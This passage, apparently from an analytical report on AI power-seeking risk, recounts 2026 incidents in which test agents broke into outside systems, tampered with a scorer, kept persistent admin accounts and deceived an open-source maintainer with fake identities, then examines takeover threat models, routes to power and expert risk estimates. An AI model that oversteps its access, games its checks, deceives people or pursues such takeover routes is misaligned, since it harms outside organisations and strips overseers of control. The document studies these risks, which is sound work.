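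This explanation is plausible and fits METR's view that o3 had learned to cheat in earlier training, but OpenAI says only that the rewards "may have contributed". To measure their effect, OpenAI would have to train a similar model without rewarding such behaviour and compare the two. Wijk and colleagues could not check the explanation because their agreement with OpenAI did not cover training.

### Claude models with an open connection

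OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the tests.

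A different model broke into each organisation. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that by coincidence had the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database of several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public code library, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. The model used credentials from one of those systems to get into a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then concluded that the target was real and stopped.

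Anthropic at first described these incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude seemed to believe that the real systems it attacked were part of the simulation. It later changed its view, and in a longer assessment it admitted that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

Its researchers showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same computer outputs, one at a time and without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. The researchers also edited the record of the run to make it clearer that the internet was real. Mythos 5 then acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking until the evidence was unmistakable.

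Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed it was a permitted target. When researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, the model became much less likely to continue. The research model stopped, but perhaps partly by luck, because it usually carried on when Anthropic reran it from earlier points.

Anthropic now blames recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. It still found no sign that any of the models had a goal beyond the assigned task.

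### The UK institute's test runs

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of an exercise in which agents had to break into simulated networks. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

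In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to pressure one of them to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real harm. On July 28, three days after the behaviour began, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the test systems and stopped the runs within about an hour.

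AISI concludes that the agents did all this to solve the exercise. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. But in others, an agent behaved the same way even though it had the instructions it needed. OpenAI (2026) adds that the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits, but did not specify what the agents could do on the open internet.

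### Faulty tests and willing agents

Some people think these cases show more about careless testing than about dangerous AI. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objects to the word "rogue" because it treats software as a person and hides other important issues. The word also suggests that an agent has abandoned its orders to pursue its own goals, whereas these agents were trying to pass a test.

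The word "escaped" in ABC News' headline *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) is misleading, because Anthropic's models used a connection that was already open. The word better describes OpenAI's agents, which had to break through controls to get online.

There is good evidence that the test set-ups mattered. In another misconfigured test at Irregular, an OpenAI model also attacked a real website that shared its name with a fictional target, so two companies' models made much the same mistake in the same testing environment. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model working on ExploitGym attacks infrastructure. OpenAI found that this tendency can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. This setup can block bad actions, and its instructions can also change what a model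 tries to do.

Faulty tests gave agents the opportunity to attack outside systems, but don't fully explain why they did it. OpenAI has not published the instructions for ExploitGym, but Wijk and colleagues report that agents were clearly told to use only the intended flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was against the rules. One wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope" but that its task was impossible and other agents were doing the same. A few agents declined to take part. Anthropic's researchers found similar behaviour in Mythos 5, which kept attacking when they gave it better evidence that the victims were real.

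An earlier attempt came from an agent that had been given an ordinary office task and had not been told to hack anything. On May 8, during training, OpenAI gave the agent a spreadsheet to complete, but the documents it needed were online and it had no internet access. The agent tried to break into the software service to reach them, but failed.

A separate dispute concerns the companies' motives. The security expert Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow, in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, that OpenAI's announcement was publicity first and an admission of guilt second. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained that few people seemed ready to accept what the attack implied. Hutchins may be right about the announcement, but the attack itself is not in doubt, because Hugging Face had reported the intrusion before OpenAI said anything.

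The cases are good evidence that agents can seek unauthorised access because it helps with an assigned task, even against explicit instructions. They also show that bad testing made this more likely. Better instructions and tighter controls would probably have prevented most of the incidents, but would not have removed the agents' tendency to seek access that helps with their task. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

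### Access, people and control

In all these cases, agents sought access mainly to complete a task, but at Hugging Face they also began to collect it for more general use. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak. It classified the reasoning of 97 as aimed at getting information about the scorer or access to it, and that of 66 as also showing a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. The researchers did not have time to check these figures closely. If the second figure is roughly right, many of the agents were seeking something like power in the sense of instrumental convergence, since credentials are useful for many purposes.

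Some agents also gained access that lasted after their run ended. In June, an agent created a lasting account in OpenAI's software service. On July 19, agents in a separate test used material that earlier agents had left to regain administrator access. At AISI, one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. Such lasting access would make agents harder to shut out, even if no agent wanted access for its own sake.

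The agents at OpenAI showed little sign of trying to survive. Some ran experiments that were likely to end their own runs, because the results would help other agents cheat. One agreed to give up a very large remaining budget. Omohundro's chess robot would presumably have done neither, but Bostrom had pointed out that software with many copies may have little reason to protect any one of them. The agents had also begun to adopt each other's goals, so the incident does not fit well with a simple account of one agent pursuing one stated objective.

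The agents rarely targeted people. Those at OpenAI mostly tried to deceive automated systems, especially the scorer. Their plan to interfere with it amounted to reward tampering, though the scorer they imagined did not exist. One agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and another vetoed the idea as manipulation. But a search of all the transcripts found at most six agents that considered alerting a human to what was happening, and none of them alerted one.

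The AISI case is more worrying in this respect, because the agent tried to deceive a maintainer who was in the way of its goal. Carlsmith's argument predicts this kind of behaviour. But the attempt was fairly crude, and an alert volunteer was enough to stop it.

People regained control in every case, so no case progressed from unauthorised access to a more serious loss of control. But they sometimes regained it slowly or without meaning to. OpenAI had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By July 23 it believed it had shut down all work involving the research model and closely related models, but it found one more version on July 29. Most of Anthropic's runs simply ended, and nobody at the company knew anything had gone wrong until the review.

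Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse most of the material because there was far too much for people to read. This is an important weakness in their account of the agents' motives. They noticed that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

### Rates and missing cases

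AISI saw unsanctioned actions in about one run in 12, while Anthropic's first review found break-ins in about one run in 23,500. The figures are so far apart because they measure different things. AISI gave its agents internet access and an exercise that sometimes looked impossible, while Anthropic counted every run in which Claude could have got online, whether or not it had any reason to. Neither these figures nor the low rates from laboratory experiments predict what would happen in ordinary use.

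Of the 533 agents active on OpenAI's message board during the main part of the attack, more than 90% took part in it. They were reading each other's messages, so this was closer to a single event than to 533 separate decisions. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most never found the board.

Case reports also lack a comparison group. The 198 problems that OpenAI's models had never solved made up 22% of the test but 93% of the problems discussed on the board during the attack. This difference suggests that impossible tasks led agents to cheat, but some of it would appear anyway because agents that had solved their problems had no reason to ask for help. To measure the effect, researchers would need to give similar agents solvable problems and the same chance to communicate.

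Anthropic has since compared models in this way, using a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after writing, correctly, that they were in a simulation, so the result may not carry over to real systems.

There are reasons to think that the reports are missing some cases because nobody noticed them. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's first report had not detected the break-ins when Anthropic contacted them. Anthropic's own search also missed a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task. A much wider search of about 481 million transcripts found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

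Outside researchers discovered another case before OpenAI had made it public. They found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki that had been almost inactive for a decade (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the company had kept quiet about the incident for weeks. Two days later, researchers had identified at least 12 more websites the agents had reached (Nolan, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, 2026). OpenAI acknowledged that it needed to be more open and said the industry has no clear standard for reporting such behaviour (Citizen Digital, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*).

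By late September, the known incidents seemed to be a small part of the total. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models had behaved problematically. Her unnamed sources said that in some of these episodes, models had escaped from test environments, tried to avoid monitoring or taken over websites. OpenAI had recently disclosed a breach of an Australian government website and a leak of 53 images from ChatGPT users.

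The total includes failed attempts as well as successful ones, and some came from tests in which researchers were trying to make a model misbehave. Most of the attempts are not known to have caused any harm outside the companies. Developers carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a low rate of misbehaviour would produce a large total.

The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the causes of the most serious ones. To make it possible to estimate from the logs how often agents behave this way, companies would also need to record how many runs had no such incident, and under what conditions.

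## Whether superior capability would be enough to control people

The agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 were pursuing test scores, and people regained control each time. A far more capable system that sought power over people would still have to gain that power and keep it. A sensible agent would not try if it expected to fail, so its chance of success affects whether it tries as well as whether it succeeds.

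### When an attempt would pay

In 2024, Carlsmith set out a framework that treats takeover as a choice. An agent faces this choice only if it makes plans, acts on them, and considers takeover as an option. It must also care about results in the world over a long enough period. A robot that must fetch a coffee within five minutes would gain nothing from a takeover that takes a month.

Such an agent compares its best plan for taking over with its best alternative, which may be to follow people's instructions. Carlsmith lists five factors in this choice: how good the alternative is, how much the agent would value having taken over, how much it dislikes the necessary steps (such as lying or killing), how likely it is to succeed, and how bad failure would be.

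Suppose success is worth 1 to the agent and failure is worth 0. If the chance of success is p, an attempt has an expected value of

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

If compliance is worth 0.6, an attempt pays only if the chance of success is above 60%. If compliance is worth 0.1, any chance above 10% is enough. More generally, where S, F and C are the values of success, failure and compliance, an attempt pays if

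p > (C − F)/(S − F)

The value of failure to the agent may be below 0, for example if people respond by building a successor that works against the agent's goals. Scruples can also lower the value the agent places on success. The table shows the chance of success an attempt would need to be worthwhile in each case.

| Value of compliance | Failure worth 0 | Failure worth −1 | Failure worth 0, scruples cut success to 0.7 |
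|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 60% | 80% | 86% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 55% | 14% |

In this example, scruples of that strength make a large difference to an agent that is fairly content, but very little to one that gets almost nothing from complying. Anthropic's blackmail tests put models in something like the latter position, since complying meant accepting their replacement. Developers could make compliance more attractive by giving a system some of what it wants, and Carlsmith thinks they may also have moral reasons to do so. But this depends on what the agent itself values, which nobody can yet determine reliably.

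The agent would also be relying on its own estimate of its chance of success. An overconfident system might try too early and fail, which would at least warn people, while a system with better judgement would wait.

### The assumption that takeover is easy

Carlsmith finds that the classic argument for AI risk, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky make it, relies heavily on the premise that some AI systems will be able to take over very easily, with a very high chance of success and by many different routes.

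If superior capability is enough to control people, most of the other factors stop mattering. An agent that is almost sure to win has little reason to fear losing. If it refuses to lie or kill, it can look for a way to take over that involves neither. And if taking over requires almost no effort, even a tiny benefit is enough reason to do it. That is why Bostrom could imagine an agent acquiring vast resources just to check that it had made 32 paperclips.

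A small risk of failure can make takeover a bad choice for an agent whose objective is to have 32 good paperclips. Suppose the agent is already 99.9% sure that its paperclips are fine, and a takeover attempt has a 1% chance of ending with them destroyed. Even if a successful takeover made the agent completely certain, trying would lower its chance of having 32 good paperclips from 99.9% to 99%, so it should not try.

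What would be left after a takeover also matters. Carlsmith imagines someone who would gladly accept a peaceful, flourishing kingdom, but who could conquer it only by destroying it with nuclear weapons. An AI system that needed working factories and power stations might face a similar choice.

Most misbehaviour by human agents is on a much smaller scale. Crawford (2023), a writer on technology and progress, gives the examples of politicians who take bribes and lawyers who overcharge their clients. This fits Carlsmith's framework, since overcharging brings a modest gain at a modest risk. Crawford also argues that companies have no economic reason to build systems that spend enormous resources on tiny improvements, because the return would be terrible. That is true, but companies sometimes end up with systems they had no economic reason to build, such as the agents that attacked Hugging Face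 for the sake of a test score.

None of this refutes the classic argument as it applies to a system that could take over easily. Carlsmith accepts that such a system would be extremely dangerous, and suspects that many sceptics mainly doubt that anyone will build one. Tarsney's results support the same conclusion, because they are most predictive for agents that could gain nearly absolute power.

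### Routes to power

Carlsmith's 2021 report lists several ways AI systems might gain power, including hacking, persuasion, money, social influence and new technology, none of which requires the system to have a body.

Money is the most flexible resource, because a system that can pay people can get physical work done. It could earn money by selling software or advice, or steal it. The people it hired might not know they were working for an AI system. But they could quit, ask questions or go to the police, and banks could freeze its accounts. A system that depended on hired people would need to keep them loyal or keep them from finding out that it was an AI.

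An AI system could use persuasion on individuals, such as an engineer with the right password, or on whole populations. A model that millions of people consult every day has an opportunity to influence them that no human adviser has had. Language models can change someone's opinion in a short conversation, but making people act against their own interests for years would be much harder. Other people and other AI systems would also be giving those people opposing arguments.

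An AI system could use computer networks to get access to money and secrets and to run more copies of itself. Crawford reports that testers found early versions of GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, ineffective at copying themselves, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. OpenAI's agents have since broken into another company's servers. But owners who discover an intrusion can disconnect machines, and power over computers becomes power over people only where people depend on those computers and cannot quickly replace them.

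Many copies acting together could follow all these routes at once. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* describes how AI systems might build collective power in stages. They might begin with labor strikes at companies that use AI workers, then pool money for research, and later protect and tax one another. Goldstein adds that they would not need a government to start a serious conflict, since a swarm of identical agents or a very large AI-run corporation might be enough.

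Some coordination seems easy for AI agents, since those that attacked Hugging Face organised themselves. But those agents had similar training and tasks, and their plan lasted only days. To hold power over people, AI agents would have to coordinate for much longer and agree on how to share what they gained.

### Dependence on people and their machines

AI systems run on chips, and a small number of factories, mainly in Taiwan, make the most advanced chips. AI systems still depend on people for physical work, so a system that destroyed the economy today would soon destroy itself. Robots could eventually do this work, but they would have to be able to build and repair more robots and everything else in the supply chain.

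An AI system probably could not do without people soon, but its dependence on them gives only limited reason to think that people would stay in charge, because rulers have always depended on the people they rule. Workers can use that dependence only if enough of them know what is happening and agree to stop work together. A system that paid well and that most people found useful might never face a strike.

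Another obstacle is that authority is divided among many institutions. A system that captured one company or government would still face the others, and armies, courts and power companies have their own staff, equipment and procedures. This division protects people less if many institutions use the same model, because copies with the same faults could then hold positions in all of them at once.

Rival AI systems might also resist a takeover, because it would threaten their goals. Bales (2024) points out in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that people under attack could use whatever AI systems they still controlled. Even if these were weaker than the attacker, they could reduce its advantage. People might also ally with some AI systems against others.

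Whether rivals would help people depends on what the rivals want. Two systems with different goals might agree to take power together and divide the gains, as human conspirators do. Matthew Barnett, of the AI company Mechanize, doubts that AI systems would unite this way. He expects them to come from competing developers with different training, and thinks that even copies of one model might want different things. He also expects their ability to coordinate to improve gradually, giving people time to notice power becoming concentrated. Whether people would notice in time depends on the pace of progress and on whether they can see the coordination at all. OpenAI's agents used their message board for days before the company understood what they were doing.

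### Slow adoption

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that new abilities spread through society much more slowly than they appear in laboratories, because companies have to redesign their work, train staff and satisfy regulators. Electric motors, for example, took decades to transform factories because owners had to rebuild the factories around them. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish a system's capability from its power, arguing that even a highly capable system has little power until people connect it to something important, and that people can choose how to do so.

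Slow adoption is a strong objection to any scenario in which a clever model controls the economy soon after its release. A hospital will not let a model run its operating theatres just because the model has proved a famous theorem. But the average rate of adoption is a poor guide to what a system could do from the places that adopt it first. AI companies already use their own agents to write code and help with research, and those agents work close to the computers that run and train future models. Slow adoption in hospitals would not prevent a system from taking control inside an AI company.

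Slow adoption should matter more for routes to control that depend on society's cooperation. It also gives people time to learn from failures before they give AI systems more important jobs, though the lessons will help only if later failures resemble early ones.

### What an attempt at extinction would require

A team at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that works on national security, asked in 2025 whether AI could kill every human. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team set aside whether an AI system would want to do this. It hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and dispersed. It then looked for such a scenario involving nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or climate change.

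The team expected some people to survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter even if an AI system could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. It considered a combination of engineered diseases a plausible threat, but the system would also have to reach communities that isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would leave some places habitable, although far more powerful greenhouse gases might not.

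The team concluded that an AI system would need four things to succeed:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control of the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to get people's help and hide its actions for long enough;
- the ability to continue without people supporting it after society began to collapse.

The last two capabilities conflict today, because a system needs people's help to carry out the plan, and the plan's success would remove those people. Vermeer still thinks it plausible that someone could build AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally.

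The analysis offers limited reassurance about control because the team considered only outcomes in which every human dies. A catastrophe that left 800,000 survivors would not have counted, though those survivors would have little say over the world's future. A system seeking power also would not need to kill anyone, and might do better by keeping people at work. Finally, the team examined only three familiar threats, so its conclusions do not cover others that a system more capable than any scientist might find.

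### Handing over decisions one at a time

People might lose power without any AI system seizing it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that even small, steady improvements in AI could weaken human influence over the economy, culture and the state. People currently influence all three partly through explicit choices, such as how to vote and what to buy, and partly because all three depend on them. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so it has reason to keep them reasonably healthy and content, even if it cares little about them.

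AI systems could remove the need for human work one job at a time. A bank might use AI to decide on loans, with staff checking every decision at first. If a rival that checks only one in ten is cheaper and faster, the bank might do the same. After some years, few people there would know how to judge a loan, and taking back the work would mean falling behind, even though nobody had decided to put an AI system in charge of lending. If similar changes happened in companies, news organisations and ministries, people might still have the formal right to overrule AI systems but lack the knowledge and bargaining power to use it.

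Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. People are relatively disempowered when their share of the economy and their influence over it shrink, even if they become richer. They are absolutely disempowered when they can no longer secure what they need, for example because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

This route avoids several of the obstacles to a sudden takeover. It needs no secret plan, it works through many scattered institutions, and competition between AI systems may speed it up. It also requires no motive to take power, so evidence that models accept shutdown would not rule it out. It therefore differs from the problem in Carlsmith's argument, though the two could combine. A system that did have that motive could take power much more easily from people who had already handed over most of their decisions.

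Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that scenarios of this kind leave out resistance. He argues that they include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. Real societies argue about new technology, form movements against it and adopt it at different speeds. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's comparison of technology to an open door that people still decide whether to walk through.

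A gradual loss of human influence to AI isn't inevitable, and a slow process leaves more room for a political response than a sudden one. But resistance depends on the same influence that people would be losing. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers. Workers who object while companies still need them could win lasting rules, but the same protest twenty years later might disrupt nothing. Competition also makes AI harder to refuse, since a bank that won't adopt it may lose customers to one that does.

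Resisting AI could also be dangerous. Jedlička expects that fear of advanced AI may cause major social conflict before such AI arrives. People might work together to limit AI, or rival countries might give it more authority in case their enemies do so first.

### Trade instead of seizure

Barnett questions whether a system that could seize power would gain anything by it. An agent that wants paperclips could sell its services and buy them. If it tried to conquer the world, it would have to fight everyone whose plans it threatened, including other AI systems, and it might be discovered before it was ready. People weak enough to defeat easily would also pose little threat to it. Barnett adds that people do not share one another's goals either, which is partly why they have laws, and most of them find it better to work within the law than to rob their neighbours.

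In Carlsmith's terms, Barnett is arguing that compliance is worth a lot. Goldstein makes the comparison with a standard model from the study of war. Two sides want shares of a pot worth 1, and the winner of a war takes whatever remains. If each has a 50% chance of winning and war destroys 20% of the pot, each can expect

0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4

Any peaceful division that gives both sides more than 0.4 is better for both than war. They could split the pot equally, or one could take 0.55 and the other 0.45. In this model, the cost of war always leaves room for a deal, as long as both sides agree on their chances of winning and can trust each other to keep the deal.

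Those conditions might not hold between people and AI systems. Suppose the AI systems think they have an 80% chance of winning, so they won't accept less than 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. People think their own chance is 60%, so they won't accept less than 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The two demands add up to 1.12, so no division can satisfy both. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are likely, because people find AI capabilities hard to measure and there has never been a war of this kind to learn from.

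Trust is a problem because AI systems keep improving. Suppose the two sides divide a new pot worth 1 every year for ten years, and a war permanently destroys 20% of each year's pot. People have a 70% chance of winning this year but only a 10% chance from next year onwards. Fighting now would give them an expected 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 a year, or 5.6 in all. If they wait, the AI side can insist on at least 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 a year from next year, which leaves people at most 0.28. Even if they get the whole pot this year, their total is at most

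1 + 9 × 0.28 = 3.52

So people would do better by attacking first, and an AI system that foresaw this might attack before they did. The AI side could solve the problem by promising to be generous later, if people could believe it, but nothing in the model makes it keep that promise.

Some of the most important things to bargain over would change the balance of power between people and AI systems. An AI system would be weaker in every later negotiation if it agreed to a working off switch, as people would be if they agreed to let it improve itself. Goldstein suggests capping improvements in AI capabilities, measuring those capabilities better, and giving AI systems a part in democratic institutions. Barnett also favours legal rights for AI systems, to give them less reason to revolt. These measures might make compliance more attractive, but rights to property and political influence would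 also give AI systems a lawful way to gain power.

### When people have little left to sell

The economist Garett Jones pointed out that powerful people today generally trade with weak ones instead of destroying them. The forum post *agi and war* replies that one reason for this restraint is the value of human work. Most of the value of production now goes to human work, and less to natural resources and machines, so a conqueror who kills the workers destroys most of what was worth taking. Once machines can do the work, that reason for restraint disappears.

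People could still trade with an AI system that was better than them at everything, because each side gains by concentrating on what it does relatively well. This principle, called comparative advantage, depends on each side keeping what it owns. Suppose a piece of land can support either one person, whose work is worth 5 a day to the system, or a group of machines, whose work is worth 100 a day. If the person owns the land and the law protects that ownership, the system could rent it, and both would gain. Without that protection, the system gains far more by taking the land than by hiring its owner.

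The trade objection therefore depends on institutions that deter AI systems from seizing people's property even after human work has lost most of its value. Laws might do this if AI systems also relied on them in dealing with one another. A system might respect a weak person's property because its own would be at risk if seizure became common. But powerful groups have often protected one another's property while taking it from outsiders, so AI systems could have stable laws that did not protect people.

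The model of war also has a limit. Goldstein restricts his analysis to AI systems with roughly human levels of power, because as the gap in power grows, the stronger side has less to lose from conflict and less reason to bargain. Barnett's argument is most convincing for the period when AI systems are strong but still need people and could lose to them.

### Animals, conquerors and physicists

People who doubt that AI systems would trade peacefully with humans often reply, "We don't trade with ants." Grace (2023), of the research project AI Impacts, thinks the reason we don't is that we can't communicate with them. Ants could do useful work for people, for example in places too small for human hands, but nobody can explain the job to them or agree on a price. People and AI systems can already talk to each other, so this obstacle would not apply.

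Being able to communicate with a more capable party does not guarantee good treatment. People can tell a sheepdog what to do and reward it for doing it, but they decide where it lives and whether it breeds. Horses worked closely with people for thousands of years, yet their numbers in the United States collapsed without a war when engines took over their work in the twentieth century.

Human dominance over other animals also seems to support the idea that intelligence brings power. But a single person without tools is no match for a chimpanzee, and people took many thousands of years to build up the knowledge and organisation that now give them control over what happens to chimpanzees. An AI system would start with much of that knowledge from its training. However, people design AI systems, test them before release and own the equipment they run on, while chimpanzees never had that kind of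 control over people. The comparison shows how large a gap in power can result from a large gap in capability, but it is weak evidence about whether people would let such a gap develop.

The Spanish conquests in the Americas are a closer match in one respect, because small forces defeated large states. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with fewer than 200 men. But Cortés had tens of thousands of local allies who wanted to end Aztec rule, and smallpox had killed many of the defenders. Pizarro arrived after a civil war. These cases suggest that divided authority can help an invader, who may find allies among people who worry more about each other than about the invader.

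Lists of famous conquests leave out the failures, so they are a poor basis for estimating how often a small, capable force wins. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528 with weapons and ambitions similar to those of the successful conquistadors, and only four of them survived.

The existence of clever people without political power suggests that superior capability would not be enough to control people. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and dozens of other scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb signed a petition asking the American president to restrain its use. They understood the weapon better than almost anyone in government, but they did not control it, because control depended more on authority, money and loyal soldiers than on intelligence.

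The example of the physicists is a useful warning against assuming that a system will rule people simply because it can solve harder problems. But the physicists were few, they had to eat, sleep and obey the law, and most of them did not want to govern. An AI system could run as millions of copies and work in every ministry at once. The differences in intelligence between people may also be too small to show what a much larger difference would do.

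### Whether AI power would leave people with none

AI systems could gain a great deal of power without people losing theirs. Bales distinguishes "power to", the ability to do a wide range of things, from "power over", the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not. When a researcher cures cancer, the researcher gains wealth and patients gain years of healthy life, so both have more power to live as they want.

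The theory of instrumental convergence is about "power to" do things, since it concerns whatever helps an agent achieve its goals. The claim that one side's gain is another's loss applies most clearly to illegitimate "power over" other people. Someone who argues directly from powerful AI to powerless humans is therefore using "power" in two senses. A sound argument has to explain how AI systems' ability to do things would reduce what people can do.

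Bales separates three ways in which people could lose out:

- Domination: AI systems hold illegitimate power over people's actions.
- Incapacitation: people can no longer get food and shelter, form relationships or otherwise build good lives.
- Disenfranchisement: humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation.

An AI system might direct people's work by paying them, while leaving them free to live well on their wages. Whether that counts as domination depends partly on whether benefiting people is enough to make power legitimate, or whether the holder must also use it for their sake.

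AI systems might have reason to control people, either to use their labour or to stop them interfering. Bales notes that these reasons would lead to control only within a fairly narrow range of capability. A weak system could not control people, and an extremely strong one might not need their work or be threatened by their resistance. In the "Goldilocks zone" between the two, a system is strong enough to dominate people and still has a reason to. Systems may pass through this zone if capabilities improve gradually. But Bales allows that the zone may not exist, because any system able to control people might already be able to ignore them.

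Even if such a system ignored people, it might still harm them by taking the land, energy and materials they need. The scope of its goals matters most here. A system whose goal is to recommend one good share purchase within the next minute needs very little, but one with an open-ended goal, such as making as much money as possible, may treat even slight human interference as an obstacle. Many systems with modest goals could also together deprive people of resources, although Bales leaves that possibility for separate study.

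Disenfranchisement could happen even if everyone lived comfortably. Bales imagines that people keep most of the Earth while AI systems use the rest of the galaxy to build a civilisation in which humans have no say. The systems might leave people there because they care slightly about them, or because people have weapons that make the Earth too dangerous to take. People could still make good lives for themselves, but they would have almost no power over what happened elsewhere.

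Barnett is much less troubled by a future in which AI systems lawfully acquire most of the world's wealth than by a violent takeover, partly because he thinks AI systems' interests might also matter morally. Even if he is right, people might be unable to reverse this outcome if they later changed their minds. As a minority with little wealth and no useful work to withhold, they would depend on the AI majority continuing to respect their rights.

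Bales concludes that the case for expecting radical disempowerment is fairly strong if AI systems become far more capable than people and pursue goals without limit, but he regards the existing arguments for those assumptions as speculative. Under weaker assumptions, total defeat is less likely, but people could still lose control of particular institutions, or become so dependent on AI systems that switching them off would do more immediate harm than leaving them on.

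## Expert estimates of the risk

Nobody can yet measure how likely people are to lose power to AI systems, so researchers have collected informed guesses. Some come from multiplying the probabilities of each step in the argument, and others come from surveys, forecasting panels, or well-known experts who have given a number in public.

### Multiplying six premises

In 2021 Carlsmith gave each of his six premises a probability, assuming each time that the earlier premises were true. He put Possibility at 65%, Incentives at 80%, Alignment difficulty at 40%, Power-seeking at 65%, Disempowerment at 40% and Catastrophe at 95%. The chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 is then

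0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

or about 5%. He would have added a point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises.

He put the probability of alignment difficulty at only 40% because he expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before release, unless a system actively hid them. He also saw a very large gap between a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and the permanent defeat of humanity.

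The total changes in proportion to the probability of each premise. Doubling Alignment difficulty to 80% raises the total to about 10%, as does treating the first two premises as certain. Cutting Disempowerment to 5% lowers it to 0.6%. When Carlsmith entered his own most optimistic and most pessimistic figures, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he said his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. By May 2022 he had raised that estimate to more than 10%.

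Estimates from other reviewers of the report varied far more widely. Thorstad put the Alignment difficulty premise at 0.1% and the total risk at 0.00002%. Soares put a similar premise at 95% and the total risk above 77%.

### Whether splitting the argument lowers the total

People are reluctant to call any claim about the future 99% certain, so each extra premise tends to lower the combined probability. Six premises at 90% each give 53%, and six at 80% give 26%.

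The premises also depend on one another. Multiplying is correct if each probability really does assume that the earlier premises are true, but that is hard to imagine properly. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI systems are hard to control, in which case each of three premises has a 90% chance of being true, and a 50% chance that they are easy to control, in which case each has a 10% chance. Taken alone, each premise has a probability of 50%, and someone who multiplied these figures would get 12.5%. The correct answer is

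0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ ≈ 0.365

or almost three times as much, because learning that one premise is true makes the others much more likely.

Carlsmith tried a version with three premises, to which he assigned probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is only weak evidence that using six premises did not distort his estimate, because he was already used to thinking in terms of six.

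In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland argues that Carlsmith should have asked what it would take to reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely, instead of what it would take for catastrophe to happen. If safety needs six successes with an 80% chance each, the chance of reaching it is only 26%. Multiplying probabilities this way makes safety look unlikely, just as it made catastrophe look unlikely in Carlsmith's version. Choosing between the two approaches requires a view on whether one serious failure would be enough to cause disaster.

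### Superforecasters on the same premises

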